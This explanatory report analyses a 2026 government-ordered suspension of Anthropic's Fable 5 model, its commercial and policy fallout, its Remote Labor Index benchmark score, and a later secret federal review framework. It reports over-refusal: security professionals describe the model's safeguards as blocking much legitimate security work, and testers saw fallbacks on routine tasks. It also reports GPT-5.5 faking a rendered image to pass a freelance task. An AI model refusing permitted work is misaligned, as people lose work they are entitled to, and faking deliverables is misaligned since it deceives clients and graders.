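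Some people had upgraded their subscriptions just to try the model. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who upgraded between June 9 and June 14 if they cancelled by June 20. The number of people who took the offer is not public. Tech Jacks Solutions also warned business customers that standard service agreements typically don't cover government-ordered suspensions. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, is the best-documented case of a business that says it depended on Fable 5.

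### Security teams

Security professionals who opposed the order wrote in an open letter that it had taken "the best models away from defenders". This was more true of Mythos 5 than of Fable 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs.

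The signers also wrote that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day. The suspension cannot have been a great loss to people who wanted the model for security work, because it refused so much of that work.

AI Village's argument about ordinary programmers was better. Attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster, and many independent and open-source developers use AI coding agents to keep up with the repairs. Many of these developers are not US citizens. On June 12, they lost access to a better coding model than the ones they could still use.

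Approved American organizations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Anthropic said its other models would stay available. These teams should therefore still have had Mythos Preview, though the company did not mention it by name. There is no public count of the flaws that went unfound or unrepaired as a result. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed the letter, made the general point in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that taking away tools that find flaws hurts defenders as well as attackers.

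### Foreign staff

Anthropic has not published how many foreign nationals it employs. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month, so losing the best version could have slowed almost any engineer there.

Foreign employees could still use Opus 4.8, and Lutnick let them use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Anthropic has not described any project that the order delayed.

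### Revenue and the share offering

Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion in May, or about $129 million a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If Fable 5 would have earned 11% of that, the share in Ramp's data, 18 days without it cost roughly $255 million, about 2% of the $11.56 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the second quarter. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have paid for Opus 4.8 instead and Anthropic had promised subscribers free use of Fable 5 until June 22.

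Anthropic still made its first operating profit that quarter. Revenue had more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, but it grew only 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. The suspension probably wasn't the cause, because almost all of it fell in the second quarter and customers came back quickly. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from business software to AI developers. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on it, second only to Opus 4.8.

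Investors had more reason to worry about a repeat. Roytburg reported that they had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told her that anyone betting on such companies should have expected the government to intervene. He predicted that the two sides would settle their dispute within 48 hours and then have another six weeks later.

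The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to quantify the risk to Anthropic. After the order, its pessimistic case had Anthropic going public as late as April 2028, at a valuation of about $627 billion. Once the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic date returned to 2027 and the valuation rose toward $720 billion. The middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so on these forecasts the order made a very bad outcome more likely but had little effect on the expected one.

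Anthropic listed the June restrictions in its prospectus as an example of government action that could recur and damage its reputation, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It also disclosed that government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, so Bove was wrong to write in July that Anthropic relied heavily on them, and the government's leverage came mainly from its ability to stop sales to other customers.

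The offering went ahead in November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock market debut, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The suspension may have lowered the price somewhat, but it did not drive investors away.

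### Reactions abroad

Two days after the shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said such things can happen when a country relies too heavily on certain models, and added, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported his remarks alongside those of Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission official responsible for technology sovereignty, who wanted Europe to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or foreign country.

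The European Union launched its sovereignty plan in early June, before the order, and the shutdown later gave the plan's supporters a vivid example. Asianet Newsable, drawing partly on posts on X, reported renewed calls in Europe for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country develops and controls itself. No European government or company appears to have published figures on what it lost.

Asian governments had the same worry. Japan and South Korea were among the roughly 15 countries with organizations in Project Glasswing. Sung Kim, founder of the Korean AI company Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses. That would protect Japan from a dispute between the US government and Anthropic,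 but the government could restrict OpenAI in the same way.

Critics said the suspension directly conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. In July 2025, Trump created a program to sell American AI abroad as a package of computing equipment, software and models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that an abrupt ban on all foreign use showed the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. An unnamed industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products.

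The argument is sensible, since a hospital or ministry that builds its systems around a model needs to know the model will still be available next year. But there is little evidence so far that the order cost American companies foreign sales. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who advises on AI, said in the same article that the order "could turn out to be a one-off" and that the program's benefits remained, although companies would need a backup plan. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He doubted this would worry Washington, because no other country was close to the United States in building data centers or producing chips.

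Governments also kept signing agreements with Washington. By early July the European Union had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Applications for the export program closed on June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the controls. No published data show whether the dispute deterred applicants.

### Did Chinese developers gain?

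Many commentators expected the order to help Chinese companies, which often let customers download and run their best models themselves. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called it "a great move for China". Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by more than 30% the following Monday, but the company had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which could explain much of the rise. Z.ai highlighted the American shutdown in its advertising.

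Usage data is a better test. Much of it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send work to many competing models. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) covers February, and Fortune (2026) covers August. Park cites CNBC's count of American companies' use of OpenRouter, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers its own gateway, and a separate Fortune (2026) article gives figures from Ramp.

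| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens | 61% in February | More than 60% in August | Gülen; Fortune |
| Chinese models' share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens | At least 30% every week from February 8, with a peak of 46% by early July | About 60% in July | Park; eWeek |
| Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 11% in April | 29% in June | Vercel |
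| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 61% in June | 65.1% in July | Vercel |
| Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering open and Chinese models | 4.5% in January | 6.1% in July | Fortune |

Chinese developers gained American business customers in 2026, but the gains began well before June. Their share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens had averaged 11% over the year before CNBC's count, and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The two counts in the table also differ. eWeek estimates 63% for the first week of July, while CNBC's highest weekly figure, published on July 7, was 46%.

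If companies had switched because Fable 5 was suspended, the Chinese share should have jumped in mid-June and perhaps fallen back in July. The published figures are too coarse to show a jump, and the share did not fall back. Lasting distrust of American suppliers could explain why it didn't, but so could price. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of Fable 5's $50. Customers also don't seem to have been replacing Anthropic. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June but accounted for less than 4% of spending.

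### The case against the order

Stamos and his colleagues published their open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on Sunday, June 14. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and about 100 by Monday, according to Fortune (2026). The signers included staff of Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

Besides wanting the two models back, the signers asked officials to consult industry and academia and to make AI policy through a democratic rule-making process, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). They also asked for transparent enforcement that gave companies time to fix a problem, and for officials to do no more than public safety required. These requests don't depend on whether Amazon's finding was minor, since a company with a serious flaw could still deserve to know what it had to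 repair.

The letter's technical argument had a drawback for Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed that calling Fable 5 "not uniquely good" at hacking risked giving up the moral high ground. Anthropic had spent months telling people that models of this class needed exceptional care.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the use of export controls. It argued that they need physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse an inspector can visit, and that an online model has none. An American could also legally ask Fable 5 a question and forward the answer to a foreigner.

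The second point is stronger than the first. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint because the company cut off users worldwide in one evening, far less time than recalling a shipment of chips would take.

R Street also accused the government of singling out a company it disliked, because GPT-5.5 remained on sale. That accusation became harder to defend on June 26, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. R Street's warning about precedent has held up better. R Street predicted that however the dispute with Anthropic ended, this and later administrations would keep the power to use against any developer that became inconvenient.

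### Defenders of the order and of federal power

Officials made most of the public case for the order. White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns affecting the United States and its allies. Sacks blamed Anthropic. The administration conceded little in June, apart from Trump's remark that he did not see the company as a threat.

Others enjoyed the irony of the suspension, because Anthropic had long argued for stronger government control of dangerous AI. Days before the order, it had called on governments to block or deter the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In its protest on June 12, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through an open process set out in law, with clear, fair rules and decisions based on technical evidence.

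Anthropic's position is consistent, since a company can support regulation and still object to being penalized under an unpublished rule. But Congress had not passed a statute setting such rules. Under Anthropic's principle, officials who believed on June 12 that Fable 5 was dangerous could only have tried to persuade the company, which they say they had already done. Anyone who thinks the danger was real can reasonably prefer that the government use a poorly suited legal power rather than none.

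The newsletter Out of Control opposed both the order and the remedy Anthropic wanted. Its writers had earlier argued against an "FDA for AI", a federal agency that would license advanced models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They considered the June order worse, comparing it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explanation. They also suspected that Anthropic might benefit, because the government had shown it could block a model and a formal licensing system would look moderate by comparison.

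Yet they too asked Congress for clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian control. AI Village accepted that countries have a right to regulate their AI companies. The critics agreed that the government needed published rules, and differed mainly on whether those rules should require permission before a release.

The four House members who questioned Lutnick on June 18 asked whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before he acted, according to the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked whether he planned similar orders for other developers and whether he would use public rulemaking if he meant to apply the control generally. They requested answers by June 26, and no written reply from Lutnick appears to be public.

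## How does the 16.1% Remote Labor Index result fit into these dates?

Fable 5's 16.1% result became public on July 1, 2026, one day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. This is the share of real freelance projects that the model completed to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test that the Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI. Fable 5 did the work before the suspension, which stopped the test at 218 of 240 projects. The center changed the figure to 15.8% later in July.

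### Freelance jobs as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do an entire paid job, from the client's brief to files that the client would accept. Earlier tests of AI agents focused heavily on programming, web research and writing. Freelancers sell a much wider range of work, so the team recruited 358 of them through Upwork and bought samples of jobs they had already done. After dropping unsuitable jobs and adding some from other sources, the team had 240 jobs.

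The median job took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that involve physical labor, conversations with a client or a long wait for results.

In one project, a client wants a 3D model and photorealistic images of a new version of their engagement ring, in rose and yellow gold, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. An agent gets this brief and the client's reference file. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three grades: a reasonable client would reject it, it is as good as the professional's, or it is better.

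The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get one of the top two grades. A near miss gets no partial credit, and a $200 project counts as much as a $10,000 one. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that three judges vote on each result and that they agree 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because judges agree easily when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. The 94.4% figure also dates from the first round of testing, and neither organization appears to have published one for Fable 5, whose work gave the judges many more close calls.

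Automated grading would be less reliable than human grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced Fable 5's result, describes an automated judge that the center had tuned to match human grades on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave the same work 6.25%. It gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave it 8.33%. GPT-5.5 had faked one attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and its actual 3D model of the room was visibly malformed when opened. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its percentages were far too high to be a useful measure of how much work they could do.

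### From the shutdown to the announcement

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | The index |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Goes on sale | Earliest start for the test, unless the center had early access |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches it off | The test stops at 218 of 240 projects |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | No result is public yet |
| July 1 | Returns worldwide | The center publishes 16.1% |
| By July 21 | On sale | The center's page shows 15.8% |

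The evidence for July 1 comes from secondary sources. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief written by an AI model, gives that date for the center's update. The newsletter issue *Show me the money* lists the result among its stories for Wednesday, July 1. Each is weak evidence alone, but they agree, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, also called the result a July update when he discussed it on July 6. It is unclear whether the post went up before or after Anthropic restored access on July 1.

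The center tested Fable 5 before the government re-authorized it, but announced the 16.1% result a day after the government lifted the controls. Some press coverage wrongly has the center confirming the result before the re-authorization. The center may well have known its result in June, since the judges needed only the finished files and could keep grading after the model became unavailable, but there is no public confirmation from before June 30.

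The center's page no longer mentions the 218 projects, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported at the time that the center could evaluate only that many before the government restricted access. "Evaluate" could mean both running the model and judging its work, but the shutdown would have interrupted only the running.

If the center began on launch day, it had a little over three days to run the projects. Each project could take up to 24 hours, so the center must have run many at once.

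### Thirty-five successes

The center published percentages but not the number of successes. The counts below are inferences from those percentages, each of which matches only one whole number.

| Automation rate | Inferred count | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1% | 35 of 218 | The result published on July 1 |
| 14.6% | 35 of 240 | The worst case, with all 22 missing projects failing |
| 23.8% | 57 of 240 | The best case, with all 22 succeeding |
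| 15.8% | 38 of 240 | The revised result |

The first figure would have been 15.6% with 34 successes and 16.5% with 36. The center's own worst case of 14.6% also works out to 35 successes. The best case is a calculation from the same count. Nobody seriously expected it, because Fable 5 would have had to go from completing about one project in six to completing every one.

The center had some reason to think the 22 missing projects would not change the result much. It said they were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If they had all been video projects, for example, or all the longest ones, 16.1% could have been a poor estimate for the full set.

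This section uses 240 for the full set because the published rates fit that total, even though the RLI team keeps 230 projects private for scoring and has released the other 10 as examples. Manus's 2.5% is exactly 6 projects out of 240, and GPT-5.5's 6.25% is exactly 15. No whole number of projects out of 230 gives either rate.

On the simplest reading, the revision to 15.8% therefore reflects 38 successes in 240 projects, with the three new ones coming from the last 22. This assumes that the judges did not change any of their first 218 verdicts. A partial update could also produce 15.8%, since 37 of 234 rounds to the same figure. Scale Labs lists the score as 15.80, although 38 of 240 is 15.83%. No count out of 240 or fewer projects gives exactly 15.80%, so someone probably rounded the result to one decimal place and then added a zero.

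The center seems to have made the change in mid-July. 新智元's July 12 article still had 16.1% on 218 projects, and the center's page had the new figure by July 21. The article's writer may have used an older copy of the page, so the change could have come before July 12.

The 16.1% figure is the interim result and fairly describes the 218 projects it covered. It differs too little from 15.8% to affect any conclusion about Fable 5, but 15.8% is better for comparing Fable 5 with other models because it appears to cover the same 240 projects as their scores.

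### How certain was the lead?

Scale Labs gives no margin of error for automation rates. One would help most readers, who want to know how Fable 5 would do on similar work, because the projects are only a sample of that work. Readers interested only in these particular projects perhaps don't need one.

A rough 95% range comes from the standard formula for a proportion. With a success rate *p* of 35/218, or 0.161, and *n* = 218 projects, the standard error is

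√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.161 × 0.839/218) ≈ 0.025.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from 16.1% gives a range of about 11% to 21%. The same calculation for Opus 4.8, which completed 20 of 240 projects (8.3%), gives about 5% to 12%.

The two models' ranges overlap slightly, but checking for overlap is a crude way to compare them. Fable 5 scored 7.7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 14 points, so it was very probably better at this kind of work. The size of its advantage is much less certain. The center called its score "roughly double" that of Opus 4.8, which is right for the projects in the test, but the data are compatible with a score anywhere from 15% higher to three times as high.

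Comparing results project by project would reduce the uncertainty about Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Both models attempted the same jobs, so the most useful cases are those where only one succeeded. If Fable 5 completed nearly every project that Opus 4.8 did, plus 18 others, its lead would be more certain than the ranges suggest. The center has not published project-by-project results.

These ranges also don't account for errors by the judges. With only 35 successes, the score would move by more than two percentage points if the judges changed their minds about five borderline projects.

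### Who did the last 22 projects?

The center most likely revised the result because it ran the remaining 22 projects after Fable 5 came back on July 1 with its stricter classifier. The center does not say when it ran those projects or under which safeguards, and it has removed the note about the 218 projects.

The cybersecurity classifier could have wrongly flagged some of the code written for tasks such as designing rings and floor plans as an attack. The center ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, where an agent writes scripts for many kinds of work. For example, it may write code to build a room in the 3D program Blender or use a command-line tool to assemble a video. The center has not said whether it had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 or how it counted refusals.

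Other testers ran into this problem even before the stricter classifier arrived. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its main index, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks. According to the article, every tester had to choose between trying to measure Fable 5 by itself and measuring what a customer would get, including the refusals and the answers from a weaker model.

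The possible effect on the RLI score is small because only 22 projects are in question. At its earlier success rate, Fable 5 would have completed 3.5 of them on average. If the classifier had been so strict that Opus 4.8 did all 22, Opus 4.8 would have completed 1.8 at its own success rate, and the final score would have been about 15.3% instead of 16.1%. In the worst case, outright refusals on all 22 would have lowered the score to 14.6%.

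The inferred result, three successes in 22 attempts, is close to the expected result for a model the new classifier had not affected. A model with Fable 5's earlier success rate would get three or fewer successes slightly more than half the time, but a model as weak as Opus 4.8 would get three or more over a quarter of the time. The revised score is therefore no evidence that the classifier made Fable 5 worse at freelance work, but 22 projects were too few to detect any harm that wasn't severe.

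### A critic and a bigger budget

Fable 5's score was far above the 2.5% recorded the previous October, but the center had also changed how it ran the test. In earlier rounds, agents had a budget of $30 per project. The center now gave the models a larger budget, better tools and a second agent to criticize their work.

The most interesting addition was a critic, a separate agent that plays a demanding client. AI agents tend to overrate their own work and submit it without checking it closely. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. For the ring, a critic might notice that the stone still has the old cut, an error that would otherwise have made the whole project fail.

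The Center for AI Safety wrote that this worker-critic loop improved results, but it gave no scores comparing runs with and without it. The center also replaced its earlier tools with ones that developers use, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Each agent could use a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip for jobs that needed one.

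These changes make the growth figures hard to interpret. The center wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is more than sixfold. The increase is just under fourfold if measured from the previous record of 4.17%, which Opus 4.6 had set with different software around it. Both the models and the set-up contributed to the growth, but nobody can say how much each contributed without running an older model in the new set-up.

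Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of help as Fable 5, which makes them a better comparison than the models of 2025. But the center allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two, citing the higher price of Fable 5's tokens. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so its budget allowed about one and a half times as many tokens.

That extra allowance may have made little difference. The center chose the budgets so that not too many projects would reach the limit, and unspent money doesn't improve a model's results. But the center did not publish how often each model reached its limit, and it said it planned to study how results change with spending. A run of Opus 4.8 with $75 per project would have been a cleaner test.

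If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on each of the 240 projects, its 38 acceptable results would have cost $36,000, or nearly $950 each. The human professionals charged an average of about $633. The model's real cost was presumably lower because many runs should have ended under the limit, and a sensible client could lower it further by giving the model only work it does well. A person would probably still have to pick out the good results, since the automated judge failed.

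Even Fable 5's better work had obvious flaws. The center showed three examples, including the ring, and wrote that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

### The score and the government's decision

There is no documented link between the RLI result and either the June 12 directive or its removal. The known accounts of the talks concern the jailbreak, the safeguards, foreign users and Anthropic's cooperation. Officials would have learned little about those subjects from an index of design, video and office work.

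The published score cannot have been a reason for lifting the controls, because Lutnick signed his letter before it came out. Officials could have heard the result privately, but no account of the negotiations mentions this.

The timing made it easy to conflate the two stories. *Show me the money* noted in its headline that the "dangerous" model led the index. The Center for AI Safety covered both stories as separate items in one issue of its newsletter and did not suggest that the score had influenced the government. The center has not explained why it published the result on the day Fable 5 returned. It may have waited until readers could use the model again, or simply have finished the grading then.

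Because of the government's decision, the center could not complete its test of Fable 5 and had to add a footnote. This is also why two slightly different scores for the model are in circulation.

### The index since July

Fable 5's record did not last long. On November 9, Anthropic released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new model an automation rate of 41.3%. The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports the same figure at the top of the November 10 leaderboard. The counts in this table are again inferences.

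| Model | Automation rate | Inferred count out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |

Fable 5.2's lead is much clearer than Fable 5's was. Its score has a rough 95% range of 35% to 47%, while the range for second-place Opus 5.5 ends at about 26%. By contrast, Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5, a difference that could easily be luck.

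Anthropic notes that its Claude scores come from models with their safeguards on, and that Fable 5.2 ran with its effort setting, which controls how much work a model puts into a task, on high. So Fable 5.2 completed two-fifths of the projects despite anything its classifiers blocked. That result doesn't show what happened with Fable 5's last 22 projects, because Anthropic had changed both the model and the safeguards by then.

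According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety said in November that the best score was doubling every three months. The overall rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year supports this, since it amounts to about four doublings. But the rise was uneven, and the score can double only once more, to about 83%, before it reaches the 100% maximum.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in July what would happen to online employment when the score reached 80%. He expected AI systems to gain economically useful skills faster than people could find new work that the systems couldn't do. Four months later the best model was halfway to 80%, which makes his question much less hypothetical than it was when Fable 5 returned.

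But a score of 80% on this index would not mean that AI could do 80% of remote work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), by two researchers at the research group Epoch AI, points out that the index's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The freelancers supplied briefs and files that held everything needed for the job. Much of an ordinary job is working out what a client or manager wants, finding missing information and changing course when the plan turns out to be wrong.

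Epoch AI has since tried the newest models on tasks from its own office. None of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

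## Did the episode set a rule for later models?

The suspension of Fable 5 set no legal rule for later models, but it changed how at least one competitor launched its next model. Two weeks after the June 12 directive, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request and waited for their agreement before selling it widely. The administration then wrote a voluntary review procedure and kept it secret. The administration is not publicly known to have blocked any model since.

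### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would start with a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. He said this was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to a person who spoke to The Information. The request came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one responsible for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

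On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman wrote in a staff memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Mythos 5 returned to approved organizations the same day, so for a short time OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models were available only to customers whose names officials had seen.

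| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| What they used | A binding license requirement | A request |
| Stated penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 companies |
| How long it lasted | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to at least July 8 |

The request did less damage because nobody lost a tool they were already using. OpenAI still objected, writing in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media.

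Earlier in June, Altman had posted that Trump's new executive order on AI "gets the balance right", according to a Lawfare article. He could consistently hold both views because the order set no waiting period before a public launch, while officials had asked for one between GPT-5.6's release to partners and its public launch.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

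### The framework of July 31

The agencies had until August 1 to design the order's voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of August 4. Officials briefed a handful of companies that day and told them that the text would stay private but that there would be a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Developers that weren't briefed would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

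Outsiders therefore have to piece together how the review works from the order and from what companies have let slip.

The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, using the classified test of hacking ability. Because the threshold is secret, a company cannot check for itself whether a new model is above it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that this approach depends on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. The nonprofit Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers keep the code private, which would leave out the open-weight models that anyone can download.

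As of early September, the White House had not disclosed who the reviewers were (Faegre Drinker, 2026). CAISI had been the government's main tester, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, so CAISI probably still does much of the testing. Its position weakened in June, however, when Cairncross and other officials halted its public reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

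The order allows up to 30 days for the process. That is a long time in this industry. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5 only 23 days after Fable 5 came back. It is not public what happens if officials are still worried after 30 days.

The order contains no penalty for a company that refuses a review, and no developer is known to have refused one. But Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic had resisted withdrawing a model with a reported jailbreak, which is different from declining to submit one for testing, but a cautious lawyer at another company would probably not rely on the government to treat the two differently.

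### What the administration has declined to release

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1 (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, but Marcus found very little in them (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

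On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records it had found. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, privileged communications |
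| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming partners cleared for early access | 46 in total | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the cybersecurity information law, confidential business information |

The messages start the day before OpenAI's limited launch and continue for twelve weeks, long after officials had agreed to the sale of GPT-5.6 to everyone. Officials must also have been clearing partners for other models, or for further releases of Mythos 5. The list does not name the labs or the models. The last date may only be when the agencies stopped searching, since it falls two days after Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

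The draft order is the only record the government offered on its legal authority for the framework. This matters less if the program is truly voluntary, because a company needs no statute to show officials its product. But a draft written before the order was signed is weak legal support for letting the government decide which of a company's customers may use the product.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government would learn what American officials fear most. Those reasons hardly apply to a time limit or a right of appeal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy in September by arguing that officials didn't have to publicize material just because it was unclassified. That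 suggests parts of the framework were unclassified, yet the government later said it could not release any of the seven pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner makes the fullest argument that the episode set a rule for later models. Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A licensing agency decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it early and when the company may sell it. Conner argues that the administration now decides all three for frontier models without a statute authorizing it, and that companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

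Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but he objects to unchecked and secret power. He suggests that officials could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, and nobody outside would know. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5, released a week before the framework was complete.

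People with different politics had reached the same conclusion earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the shutdown, argued that the government had effectively created a licensing regime by showing that it would force a model off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) regarded the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof that the June 2 order had set up involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

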